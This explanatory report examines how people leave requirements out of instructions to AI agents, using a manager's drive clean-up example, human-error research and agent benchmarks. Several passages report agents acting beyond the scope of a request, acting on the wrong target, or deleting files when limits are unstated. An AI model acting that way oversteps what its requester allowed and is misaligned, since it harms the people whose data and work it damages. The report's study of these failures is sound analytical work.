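# Errors of omission when people specify tasks for autonomous AI agents

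## What counts as an omission in an instruction

When one person gives a task to another, an error of omission is a requirement that the first person needed to state but left out. People make such errors with contractors and junior colleagues, and now also with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools and decides what information it sees. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) treats the two as one unit, because any test of an agent tests both together. The harness matters for omissions because a requirement left out by the requester, the person who gives the agent its task, may still reach the agent through a standing instruction file or the description of a tool.

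Suppose an operations manager tells an agent on a Thursday, "Clear out the old customer exports on the shared drive before Friday's migration." Her company is moving its files to a new storage service, and nobody wants to pay to move years of spreadsheets that staff exported from the customer database. The manager has given the agent write access to the drive, so it can list, read, move and delete files there. A colleague would probably accept her instruction as it is and get started.

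Yet the sentence leaves a lot out. She wants the agent to leave everything else on the drive alone. Some of the exports fall under a legal hold, which is a duty to preserve documents for a lawsuit. Somebody has to close the write access when the job is over. A nightly report reads two of the files. She has not decided what counts as "old." The agent also has to work through the folders in some order, but she does not care which.

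### Unstated requirements and omissions

Each of these points is an unstated requirement: something the result or the work must satisfy that is absent from the instruction. The order of work barely qualifies, but the agent still has to settle it. An unstated requirement is an omission only if this particular agent needed it in the instruction for the task to come out as the requester wanted. For example, the manager doesn't need to mention the legal hold if the harness loads the company's list of holds at the start of every job. With a harness that doesn't, she may lose a lawsuit because she left it out.

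Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured the difference by taking tasks with complete instructions, having a model remove one or two pieces of information from each, and running agents several times on each shortened version. They classed the missing information as outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and others ended differently, and benign if every run succeeded. From 13 simulated office tasks they produced 233 shortened versions, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. These counts overstate how often omissions cause failure in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured information that looked both critical and hard to guess, and because agents seldom completed office tasks from this source in full even with nothing removed.

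The remaining 18 versions had become new tasks. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a complete request to find all users. Agents carry it out every time, and the requester gets the wrong list. Pu and colleagues discarded such cases because they wanted instructions whose omissions could be detected, but these are the cases to worry about for anyone who gives tasks to agents. The manager's sentence without the legal hold is of the same kind, since it reads as a complete request to delete some files.

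Defining omissions relative to the agent also affects who is to blame for a failure. Anthropic describes a test that asks an agent to write a script but doesn't specify a file path, even though the grading program looks for the script at one particular path. An agent can write a sound script and still fail because the test writer omitted the path.

### What can be lacking, and in what way

An instruction is underspecified when it and the available context together do not settle what the agent should do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) sorts the possible gaps by the role the information plays. The goal is the result the requester wants, including what counts as finished. The context is the facts the agent needs to produce that result, such as which files, source or system to use. The limits, which the paper calls constraints, cover what the agent may not do, whose approval it needs and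 what it must preserve.

In the manager's sentence, whether to delete the exports or move them to an archive is part of the goal, since "clear out" could mean either. The cut-off for "old" is also part of the goal, because it determines which files should be gone by Friday. The nightly report is context. The legal hold and the wish that the agent leave the rest of the drive alone are both limits. Pu and colleagues use a fourth heading for inputs such as data sources, and they count thresholds as constraints, which would include the cut-off for "old". The narrower sense of "constraint" is more useful here, because breaking a limit does a different sort of harm from misjudging a threshold.

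Any of the three can be missing or ambiguous. Information is missing when neither the instruction nor its surroundings supply it, as with the legal hold. It is ambiguous when they supply something that has more than one reasonable reading, as with "old". Ambiguity depends on the world as much as on the wording. Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) explains that the descriptions people keep in memory need only be precise enough to distinguish the target from the alternatives, and that a description that usually works fails once several similar items match it. "The customer exports" was precise when the drive had one such folder. If the Dublin office has since added a second, the same phrase is now ambiguous.

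Huang and colleagues tested instructions with vague or missing parts on 48 tasks, using 20 combinations of model and harness. Given the full instruction, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs, where success meant finishing the task without breaking any of its limits. The success rate fell to 25.0% when the goal was vague and 12.5% when it was missing. It was 27.8% with vague context and 19.4% with none, and 33.7% with vague limits and zero with none. The researchers had put tools for forbidden actions within the agents' reach, so the zero describes those tasks and not agent work in general.

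By these numbers, missing information does more damage than ambiguous information. Pu and colleagues, however, found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents into confident wrong assumptions, whereas outright deletions gave them a chance to notice the gap and ask. The two findings are compatible because nobody answered the agents' questions in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues estimated that, with full answers, the success rate would have been 36.6% when the goal was missing and 31.6% when it was vague. When limits were missing, full answers would have raised it only from zero to 3.2%. An agent can hardly fail to notice that it has no goal, but it can carry out an instruction without noticing that the limits are missing.

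### How a requirement drops out

Sorting gaps by content does not explain how a requirement that the requester cares about gets left out of the instruction. The psychologist James Reason's classification of human error helps explain this. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he sorts errors by what the person intended. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who fails to reduce a dose for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need less, has made a mistake.

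All three occur when people write instructions. The manager makes a slip if she types "customer imports" when she means "customer exports". It is a lapse if the legal department told her about the hold on Tuesday and she did not think of it on Thursday. She makes a mistake if she writes exactly what she meant to write because she wrongly believes that nothing uses the exports any more.

Reason also lists four stages at which an action can be omitted: forming the plan, storing the intention, carrying it out, and checking. He argues that because an action can be lost at any of these stages, omissions should be the most common type of error, and he reports that they are. He was describing people's own actions, but the stages also apply fairly well to writing an instruction.

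While forming the plan, the manager may think about storage costs and Friday's deadline but never about the hold. Or she may think of the hold on Tuesday and decide to mention it to whoever clears the drive, but then she has to remember that intention for two days. Psychologists call this prospective memory. Dismukes (2012) explains that it is fragile because nobody prompts the person when the moment comes, so she must remember on her own that she meant to act. The diary study *Everyday memory failures across adulthood* gives the example of someone who means to pass on a message to a colleague at work and does not think of it on seeing her.

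Suppose the manager still intends to mention the hold when she sits down to write on Thursday. The telephone rings after she types "shared drive", and she comes back believing that she has already typed the exception. Reason describes how people returning to a task after an interruption think they are further along than they are and skip a step. She rereads the sentence before sending it, but nothing on the screen draws her attention to the missing exception. Norman gives the same reason for why memory lapses in general are hard to detect.

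Reason and Norman classify early forgetting differently. Reason defines a lapse as a failure to store or carry out an intention already formed. Norman includes "memory-lapse mistakes", in which someone forgets part of the goal or the plan itself. A manager who knew about the hold but never thought of it while planning fits Norman's category better than Reason's. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, acknowledges that some errors do not fit a single category. For instructions, the useful distinction is between what the requester knew and what she did not, so "lapse" here means any case in which she knew about something but failed to recall it when she needed it, at whatever stage.

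### Five kinds of unstated requirement

That line suggests sorting unstated requirements by how present they were in the requester's mind. The classification below is this report's own, and nobody has tested whether different judges would apply it the same way.

| Kind | In the example | The requester's state of mind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Leave everything else on the drive alone | Takes it for granted and leaves it unsaid on purpose | The agent's own assumption |
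| Forgotten | Keep the files under legal hold; close the write access afterwards | Knows it, but did not think of it while writing | A reminder |
| Unknown | A nightly report reads two of the files | Has never heard of it | An inspection of the drive and of what uses it |
| Undecided | How old "old" is | Has not made up her mind | A decision |
| Delegated | The order of work | Does not mind | The agent's own choice |

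Only the forgotten requirements are lapses. The manager leaves out the obvious ones because speakers routinely count on listeners to supply them, not because her memory fails. She never knew about the nightly report, so leaving it out is a mistake in Reason's sense. She has no view about the cut-off date to forget. She has left the order of work to the agent, which is much of the point of having one. The write access belongs with the forgotten items because she opened it herself that morning, and closing it is a step left over after the main job, the kind that studies of forgotten steps single out.

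The distinction matters because a response that works for one kind of omission can fail badly for another. If the agent asks whether any of the files are under a legal hold, the manager can tell it, because she already knows. If it asks whether anything still reads the files, she will say no in good faith, and the agent will be worse off because it now has a false assurance from the person in charge. Searching the scheduled jobs would have been better. The cut-off date requires her to make a decision, perhaps after talking to the finance team, and she would reach it faster if the agent proposed a date and listed the affected files than if it asked an open question.

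Asking about obvious requirements mostly wastes the manager's time, but an agent that gets them wrong can do serious damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 69 families of software-operations tasks drawn from real incidents. They scored two failures separately: acting on the wrong target and acting beyond the scope of the request. An agent that deletes this year's exports has acted on the wrong target. If it deletes the right exports but then tidies the neighbouring folders, it has gone beyond its scope and broken a requirement the manager would have thought too obvious to write down.

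The agent cannot tell the five kinds of omission apart from the instruction alone, because in each case the requirement is missing. The same missing requirement can also be a different kind of omission depending on who writes the instruction. If the manager's deputy had written it and nobody had told him about the lawsuit, the legal hold would be unknown rather than forgotten, and he would confidently give a wrong answer if the agent asked him about it.

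### A requirement recognised only after the damage

On the Monday after the migration, the manager learns that one of the deleted spreadsheets was the only copy of a list of customers who had asked the company never to contact them. "Obviously we needed to keep that," she says. There are at least four possible explanations for her reaction. She may have thought the point was too obvious to mention. She may have known about the list but not thought of it, which would be an ordinary lapse. Reason describes people who believe they have completed a plan and later find that they left something out, such as a letter still lying on the hall table. She may never have known that the list was on the drive. Or she may have known it was there but never considered whether to keep it, and decided that it should have been kept only on Monday, when she saw the consequences of losing it.

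How she would have answered a neutral question on Thursday is a better test than her recognition, because she would say the same sentence in all four cases. If "Is any of these files the only copy of something?" would have brought the list to mind with no new facts, she had forgotten it. If somebody would have had to tell her that the list was there, it was unknown to her. If she would have had to weigh whether to keep it, it was undecided. If she would have answered "Yes, and naturally you'd keep that," it was obvious to her, and she misjudged what the agent would assume.

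Nobody can run this test on Monday, because the manager now knows what happened and her account of what she would have said on Thursday is poor evidence. Old messages can help, such as one from the previous month in which she told a colleague where to find the list. Often there will be none, and the case will fit two or three kinds of omission. Sorting omissions into kinds is therefore more useful for preventing them than for assigning blame. A routine question about sole copies would have reminded her of the list if she had forgotten it, and a search for duplicates elsewhere would have revealed the danger even if she had never heard of the list.

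Some late discoveries involve no error by the requester. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's example of a pedestrian who fails to cross the street because returning space debris hits them, though they did nothing wrong. Similarly, if the legal department imposes the hold an hour after the manager sends the instruction, she hasn't forgotten anything, because the instruction was adequate when she wrote it. The agent may be the only one who can still find out that the situation has changed.

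### Where the analogy with forgotten steps breaks

Reason's stages describe a person who both forgets a step and performs the task. Someone who walks away from the photocopier without the original had the only chance to notice it. With an instruction, one party forgets and another acts, so the second may notice what the first left out. When the agent opens the folder, it may find a file named "HOLD - do not delete", or a log showing that a process read a spreadsheet at two that morning. Norman observes that teams stuck on a wrong diagnosis sometimes recover only at a change of shift, when newcomers look at the events afresh. The agent is in a similar position because it doesn't share the manager's settled idea of what the exports are.

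The second party also changes the form the error takes. Safety specialists distinguish errors of omission, such as missing a step, from errors of commission, such as using the wrong control. A forgotten step in a procedure usually leaves something undone, whereas a forgotten limit in an instruction usually leads to something being done, as when the manager omits a line and the agent deletes a file. The write access in the example is the exception, since that omission does leave something undone and the access stays open.

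Involving a second party does not guarantee that an omission will be caught. Norman reports that a checklist works best when two people go through it together, one reading and the other acting. When one person does the work and another checks it later, each relaxes, believing the other will catch any error. A manager can easily come to rely on the agent to raise problems, while the agent treats her instruction as complete. The agent may also fill the gap badly. Reason's general rule is that when a mental process is incompletely specified, the mind falls back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. Language models are not minds of the kind he studied, but the hazard is easy to see in the example, where the familiar way to clear out a folder is to delete what is in it.

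## Predicting which requirements people will forget

Forgetting has patterns, so a requester can do more about it than check everything. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason argues that the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. One of his examples is train drivers passing red signals on the British railways. Studies traced a very large share of these incidents to a fairly small number of signals, which suggested that the problem was more with signals that were badly placed or hard to see than with careless drivers.

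The things people leave out of instructions may cluster in the same way. If they do, requesters and agent designers can check for omissions where they are likely. But most of the evidence concerns people who forgot a step in their own tasks, and not all of it applies to people writing instructions for another party.

### Steps that invite omission

In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, Reason (2002) argued that the steps people tend to leave out have recognisable features, so an analyst can identify them in advance. He tested this with the office photocopier, predicting that the most common omission would be leaving the last original in the machine. When 95 people then rated 15 possible omissions, they rated that one highest.

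People easily forget to take the original out of the photocopier because they already have the copies they came for and the lid hides the original. With a long document, they have to remove each page to make room for the next, but nothing makes them lift the lid again after the last page. The ratings are weaker evidence than a count of forgotten originals would be. People may remember this omission especially well because the next user finds the page and brings it back.

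Reason's chapter, cited earlier, also describes change of any kind as a powerful cause of error, because people tend to do the familiar version of a task when they meant to do something different this time. He estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are of this sort. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died when it hit a low railway bridge. Reason adds that he himself easily forgets other people's requests.

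The legal hold in the running example has both problems. It is an exception to the usual clear-out, and the request came from the legal department rather than the manager. If she has sent much the same message before every previous clear-out, she will easily recall the old wording, which doesn't mention a hold.

### Steps left over after the goal

Taking the original out of a photocopier and collecting the change from a vending machine are post-completion steps, which remain after the main goal has been reached. People know they should do these steps and usually do, but they continue to forget them occasionally.

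People make a postcompletion error when they forget a step that remains after they have achieved their main goal. Byrne and Bovair (1997) explained these errors by the limits of working memory, which holds the few things a person is dealing with at the moment. Li, Blandford and colleagues summarise Byrne and Bovair's experiment in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*. Participants played a computer game in which they had to switch on a tracker, destroy an enemy ship and then switch the tracker off. Some also had to remember letters while they played. People with a large working memory and no letters to remember left the tracker on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for people with a small working memory who had to remember letters. On Byrne and Bovair's account, destroying the ship satisfies the main goal, and if working memory is crowded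 at that moment, the player forgets to switch off the tracker.

Li and colleagues tested how interruptions affect the same kind of step. In their first experiment, published in 2008, 35 students learned to run a simulated doughnut machine. For each order, they worked through five compartments in a fixed sequence, with nothing on the screen to show their progress. They then pressed a button to get a report on the batch, dismissed the report, and had to press the button again to clean the machine before turning to a second computer for the next order. In four of the 11 test orders, an arithmetic task replaced the display for 75 seconds just before the cleaning step. In another four, the interruption came earlier, and the remaining three had no interruption.

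Participants left the machine dirty 29.8% of the time when they were interrupted just before the cleaning step, compared with 8.9% when the interruption came earlier and 8.6% when there was none. The researchers excluded two people who never cleaned the machine, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the procedure rather than forgotten the step. The same distinction applies to requirements, which a person may have forgotten or never known.

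Li and colleagues explain the result with a model by Altmann and Trafton in which the memory of a goal fades with time unless something revives it. In a practised procedure, each step revives the memory of the next. Dismissing the report would normally have prompted the participant to clean the machine, but after 75 seconds of arithmetic the prompt had faded, and the screen was already displaying the request for the next order. Interruptions earlier in the task disrupted the cleaning step less because the remaining steps could still prompt it as usual.

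Interruptions also make errors more likely in the middle of a task. Participants went to the wrong compartment 22.6% of the time just after an interruption, compared with 0.6% otherwise. But they forgot the cleaning step fairly often even without an interruption.

The second experiment is closer to the situation of the manager, who was told something on Tuesday, acknowledged it, and had to act on it later, after other work. The machine needed cleaning after only a third of the orders, and at the start of each of those orders participants had to click "OK" on a message telling them so. They still failed to clean it in about 27% of the orders that required it, compared with 16% over the whole of the first experiment. The two experiments used different people, so this comparison is loose.

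Reminding people early does not seem to help much. In a study by Chung and Byrne that Li and colleagues review, a cue just before the player had to switch off the tracker eliminated the error, while an earlier cue made no reliable difference. Byrne and Davis tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining, but none of these worked better than practice alone. The change that worked was rearranging the game so that the player had to switch off the tracker before the task counted as complete.

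Closing the write access in the running example is a step of this kind. Once the exports are gone, the manager has what she wanted, and the open access causes no trouble she would notice. A team that often gives agents this kind of job could copy Byrne and Davis's rearrangement by defining the job as finished only when the exports are gone and the access is closed.

### Routine steps whose cue has gone

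Long experience does not protect people from forgetting. In *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, Dismukes describes the August 1988 crash of Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth, which killed 14 people. The crew had shut down one engine to save fuel while they queued for take-off. They had restarted it and were running through their checklists when the controller unexpectedly sent them ahead of the other aircraft and cleared them for take-off 30 seconds later. In the rush, they did not notice that they had never set the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give a large aircraft enough lift to climb at take-off speed. When the flight engineer read out that item on the checklist, the first officer answered at once that they were set. The warning system that should have caught the error had a mechanical fault.

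Dismukes counts 27 major airline accidents in the United States between 1987 and 2001 that crew error caused or contributed to. In five of them, including this one, a pilot's accidental omission of a normal step was central. The pilots had all performed the omitted step correctly on thousands of earlier flights. In each case the other pilot didn't notice the omission, and the crew didn't catch it when they ran the checklist.

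Five in 27 is a share of accidents, not the rate at which crews forget the flaps. It excludes the flights on which a crew forgot them but a warning sounded in time, and the overwhelming majority of flights, on which nobody forgot anything.

Dismukes thinks that expert pilots have too many routine steps to decide consciously on each one, so they rely on the situation to prompt them and may forget a step when the prompt is missing. He cites an airline captain who landed his private aeroplane with the wheels up. The captain usually lowered the wheels when the runway passed under his wing as he flew alongside it. This time he flew straight in, so the runway never passed under the wing. Putting a step off has a similar effect. If there is slush on the taxiway, a crew may put off setting the flaps, and they then have to remember to do it without the normal sequence to prompt them.

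Dismukes calls his account of the mental processes quite speculative, since field studies cannot settle such questions. But the account fits the doughnut experiment, in which people left out the step that no longer had a prompt.

Handing work to an agent may remove prompts in much the same way. Suppose that in earlier years the manager gave the clear-out to a colleague in the records team who always asked, "Anything on hold?", so she never had to remember the hold herself. This year she gives the job to an agent that does not ask. She may not realise that she has lost a reminder, because she never thought of her colleague's question as one. If this is right, the requirements most at risk when a team starts using agents are the ones that somebody else used to bring up.

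### Putting numbers on omission

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human errors so that engineers assessing the safety of nuclear plants can include them in the same calculation as equipment failures. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divide the work into three phases: identifying the errors people could make, modeling how each might contribute to an accident, and assigning each a probability. In one of the methods they teach, a routine action starts with an error probability of 0.001, which the analyst multiplies by factors for conditions such as stress and time pressure. An incomplete procedure has a multiplier of 20, which raises the probability to 0.02. This multiplier describes the effect of an incomplete procedure on the person following it, not how often writers leave procedures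 incomplete.

For the writer there is an estimate in an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out its figures in a draft for comment. Four of them bear on instructions:

| Error | Estimated probability | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an item that the writer meant to include in a written procedure or informal list | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
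| Forgetting to act on an oral instruction with one item | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Forgetting an item from an oral instruction with five items, not written down | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Failing to restore an untagged valve after finishing maintenance on it | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Putting the valve back is another post-completion step. Swain and Guttmann apply the 0.05 figure even to a maintainer who has a written list with boxes to tick, because they think maintainers see their job as fixing equipment and not as putting valves back. For an ordinary step on such a list, they put the probability of omission at 0.001 to 0.003, provided the person uses the list correctly.

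The first row in the table is closest to the manager's task, but it applies only to items the writer intended to include. Swain and Guttmann say they had no way of determining what else a procedure ought to contain, though missing content was a real problem. A review of the emergency procedure for loss of coolant at Three Mile Island, where a reactor had partly melted in 1979, found that it did not tell operators what to do if the high-pressure injection system had started automatically. The reviewers looked at 15 written procedures relevant to the accident and judged only seven adequate.

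For the legal hold, the figure of 0.003 applies only when the manager sits down on Thursday meaning to mention it and then fails to. It doesn't cover the case where she never thinks of the hold, or her omission of the nightly report, which she has never heard of.

Swain and Guttmann also gave no probability for errors in updating procedures. Two other researchers had visited five plants, none of which had a systematic way to find out which procedures a change would affect, so the staff relied on memory. A standing instruction file for an agent has the same weakness. Someone writes it carefully, but when a folder later moves or a lawsuit begins, nobody remembers to update the file.

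The handbook's estimates rest largely on judgement. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion guide, explains that most of them are extrapolated from similar tasks performed outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty ranges are subjective rather than statistical. Unless otherwise stated, the estimates assume qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working under normal conditions and without unusual stress. Bell and Swain tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find it.

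### An instruction with forty requirements

Even a small probability matters when an instruction is long. Suppose that a requester has 40 requirements to state, that each has the same probability p of dropping out, and that leaving out one makes it no more likely that she leaves out another. Each requirement then survives with probability 1 − p, and all n of them survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is missing is therefore

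1 − (1 − p)^n

A writer who omits three items in a thousand (p = 0.003) would omit at least one item from about 11% of 40-item instructions (1 − 0.997^40). The ends of Swain and Guttmann's range, 0.001 and 0.01, give about 4% and 33%.

The assumption that the omissions are independent is weak. Swain and Guttmann usually make it for the steps of a written procedure, except where one step obviously affects another. But the requirements in an instruction are often remembered or forgotten together. The manager may have heard about the hold, the people to notify and the folder to avoid in one conversation with the legal department. If she doesn't think of that conversation on Thursday, she will leave out all three.

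If the 40 requirements fall into eight groups of five, and people always remember or forget all the members of a group together, the chance of at least one omission drops to 1 − 0.997^8, or about 2.4%. The average number of missing requirements per instruction stays at 40 × 0.003 = 0.12. Faulty instructions are therefore rarer than when the items are independent, but each lacks at least five requirements instead of usually one.

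Human reliability analysts have formulas for the probability that a person who has made one error will make a second. In the course by Kelly and Boring, the formula for moderate dependence between the errors is (1 + 6p)/7, where p is the probability of the second error if the two were independent. This raises a probability of 0.003 to about 0.15. For high dependence, the formula is (1 + p)/2, which raises it to about 0.5. Anyone who finds a requirement missing from an instruction therefore has a reason to check whether related ones are missing too, such as those that came from the same person or meeting.

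The value of p probably also changes as the list grows. In the table above, the probability of forgetting an oral item rises from 0.001 with one item to 0.1 with five. If five items each had an independent 0.001 chance of being forgotten, the chance of forgetting any of them would be only about 0.005. These estimates are for people receiving instructions, not writing them, but a manager who writes from memory also has to hold several things in mind at once. The 11% figure illustrates how a longer list can make even a careful writer more likely to omit something, but it is not a forecast for any particular person.

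### Looking for omissions before they happen

A requester who wants to find the gaps in a particular instruction needs a procedure, such as the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), more than an estimate of how likely errors are. In SHERPA, the analyst breaks a task into steps, checks each step against a fixed list of error types, and notes which errors could plausibly occur, what would follow, and what might prevent them.

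*Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* applied the method to preparing a prescription. The analysis divided the work into nine sub-tasks and found 88 potential errors. Producing the labels and the final check of the medicines had 28 each, together nearly two thirds of the total. The analysis did not count actual errors, and analysts will tend to find more potential errors in a step they divide more finely.

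SHERPA has one error type for communicating wrong information and two for leaving information out, "information not communicated" and "communication incomplete". An analyst can apply the two omission types to the manager's job to list what her sentence is likely to lack.

| Step in the job | Error type | What the instruction may lack | Why she might leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the files | Communication incomplete | The cut-off date for "old" | The word seems to settle it |
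| Set exceptions aside | Information not communicated | The legal hold | It was someone else's request and departs from the usual job |
| See what depends on the files | Information not communicated | A request to search the scheduled jobs | She does not know about the nightly report |
| Remove the files | Communication incomplete | Whether to delete or archive | "Clear out" sounds like a complete request |
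| Report back | Information not communicated | Who should get a list of what has gone | It comes after the goal |
| Restore the drive | Information not communicated | The closing of the write access | It comes after the goal and nothing draws attention to it |

Another analyst might divide the job differently and get different rows. The method also does not distinguish what the manager forgot from what she has not decided or never knew. The row about dependencies is still useful because it makes someone consider whether anything uses the files.

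SHERPA can find an error only in a step that the analyst has listed. If nobody thinks of "restore the drive" as part of the job, the table has no row for it and the write access stays open. After writing down the steps, the analyst can use the features described earlier to look for missing ones, by asking what remains to be done once the goal has been reached, what is different from last time, and who else had a request. None of this is worth doing for a small job that is easy to undo, but it is worth doing before deleting years of customer files, when it would take perhaps ten minutes.

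### The objection that "human error" is a hindsight label

The safety researchers David Woods, Richard Cook and their colleagues object to this way of talking. They regard "human error" as a label that people apply once they know that things went badly. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how those in charge then tend to blame erratic people and call for removing them from the job, retraining their colleagues and urging them to try harder, and adding more rules and automation. Researchers who look closely at the system in which those people worked reach a different conclusion. A 1994 report from CSERIAC, an American defence centre for ergonomics, likewise traces the behaviour of people at the "sharp end", who do the work, to organisational processes and the design of technology at the "blunt end".

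The objection has some force against the idea of an omission in an instruction. Suppose two managers at different companies send their agents exactly the same sentence, but only one of the companies is facing a lawsuit. Only that company's manager has made an omission, and she may not find out until her lawyers call. Everyone will then say she should obviously have mentioned the legal hold, but when she wrote the instruction, it was one of a great many facts about the drive, and she was right to leave out nearly all of them.

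If the company responded by telling the manager to be more careful, it would leave the other problems in place. The legal department told her about the hold in conversation, nobody recorded it where the harness could load it, and the company gave an agent permission to delete files that the law required the company to keep.

But the objection does not show that omissions are unpredictable, because hindsight cannot explain predictions made beforehand. Li and colleagues defined what would count as an error and taught participants the correct procedure before they used the doughnut machine. They predicted that participants would be most likely to forget the last step if interrupted just before it, and they were. Reason also identified leaving the original in the photocopier as a likely omission before he had his ratings.

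The same experiments support much of what the critics recommend. Praise and retraining reduced post-completion errors no more than practice did, while a change in the task removed them. Reason himself writes that we cannot change the human condition but can change the conditions in which people work. Kelly and Boring include both views in the same course, where they teach students to calculate error probabilities and also present the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that an error is a symptom of deeper trouble and should be the starting point of an investigation.

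The sensible compromise is to use the word "omission" when predicting what an instruction is likely to lack, but to be wary of it when explaining a failure afterward. Somebody can act on the prediction before the agent starts. After a failure, it is usually possible to find out who forgot the requirement, but knowing this does little to prevent the next omission.

### What carries over to instructions

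The findings about which items people forget plausibly carry over to requests for AI agents, because they depend on how people remember intentions, not on the particular task. A requester also has to remember each requirement at the right moment, often after an interruption and with other work waiting. Requesters are probably most likely to forget requirements that come after the main goal is met, that differ from the usual job, that began as someone else's request, or that a colleague used to ask about.

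The match is imperfect, however, because people may not write instructions in the order of the work. Someone interrupted just before the last step of a job is more likely to forget that step. If the telephone rings while the manager is writing, she is more likely to forget whatever she was about to type, which could be the first step or an exception in the middle. Writing also has its own completion point. The manager's sentence feels finished because it names an action, an object and a deadline, so she is more likely to leave out anything she has not yet mentioned.

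People may also be more likely to omit something from the middle of a job when they write instructions than when they do the work, although these studies don't show how much more likely. On the doughnut machine, each step prompted the next. The manager writing instructions at her desk goes through none of the steps, so she never sees the file with "HOLD" in its name.

These rates can't be applied directly to people who specify tasks for agents. Li and colleagues designed their task to provoke an error that is normally hard to produce in a laboratory, so their 29.8% is not an estimate for offices. Dismukes's five accidents in 27 come from a field where crews follow detailed written procedures and cross-check each other. The estimate of 0.003 assumes that the person writing a plant procedure or working list already knows what to include. A manager who types one sentence to an agent between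 meetings is in none of these situations, and her rate could easily be higher.

None of these studies tested whether the features above predict what people leave out of instructions to agents. Reason, Li and colleagues, and Dismukes all studied people who left out a step in their own work. Swain and Guttmann considered people who write for others, but their figure is a standard estimate that they applied to many kinds of omission, not a count of what writers left out. A proper test would compare real instructions to agents with what the requesters turned out to need, and check whether the features predicted the missing items.

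## What people leave out when they instruct an agent

People forget some requirements when they write instructions, but they leave others out on purpose because they expect the listener to supply them. This usually works between colleagues. It works less well with an agent, and people seldom find that out while they are still writing.

### Saying no more than necessary

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people cooperate in conversation by following a few maxims, mostly without thinking about them. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. If the manager told a colleague to clear out the customer exports "but not the payroll records, and please don't change anyone's password", the colleague would wonder why she had mentioned payroll records and passwords.

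Building on Grice's ideas, the linguist Laurence Horn distinguished two conflicting ways listeners can infer what speakers leave out. When people hear "He broke a finger", they assume the usual case, that the finger was his own. When they hear "He entered a house", they assume the house was not his own, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

The manager mentions no exceptions. A colleague who knows that the company never deletes files under legal hold assumes the rule still applies and keeps those files. An agent that doesn't know the rule may conclude that she would have mentioned any exception, and delete everything. Both readings are reasonable, so whether she has said enough depends on what the listener already knows.

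### Overestimating what the listener knows

To judge how much to say, a speaker needs some idea of the common ground, the knowledge and assumptions she shares with the listener. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people establish it as they talk, a process they called grounding. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) lists several biases that lead people to overestimate common ground. One is the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of reasoning like someone who lacks one's knowledge. Another is the "illusion of transparency", in which speakers think their intentions are clearer than they are and so say less than the listener needs.

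Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, measured this kind of overestimate in 1990. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, she asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while someone else tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half the songs. Listeners identified three out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers heard the tune in their heads and assumed it came across in the taps.

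Tapping removes almost everything that makes a song recognisable, so written instructions should be understood far more often than 2.5% of the time. But people who write instructions can misjudge their clarity in the same way. When the manager rereads her sentence, she knows which folder she means and roughly what she would call "old", so both seem clear from the sentence.

Common ground is harder to estimate with an agent than with a colleague. A manager knows which meetings her colleague attended, but an agent may know more about data-retention law than anyone in the company and still not know what the legal department told her on Tuesday. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) argues that because AI assistants seem fluent and good at reasoning, users often assume they can work out missing goals for themselves. The agent can't easily correct this assumption because, as *Finding Uncommon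 Ground* (2025) points out, it does not know which parts of its knowledge the user shares.

People may also be less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believe they are working with an AI. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie that found this.

A memory of earlier conversations helps an agent only if it records what the user and the agent agreed. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when her passport expired. The memory software still stored the suggestion as her preference. When she later wanted another audiobook, all four agents tested followed it without checking.

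People leave some of what they know out of their instructions because they don't think of it as knowledge. Requirements engineers, who establish what a software system has to do, call this an "unknown known". *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023) defines it as relevant knowledge that users have, consciously or not, but have not yet put into words for the developers. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) says a language model is unlikely to fill such a gap, because needs that nobody has written down rarely appear in its training text.

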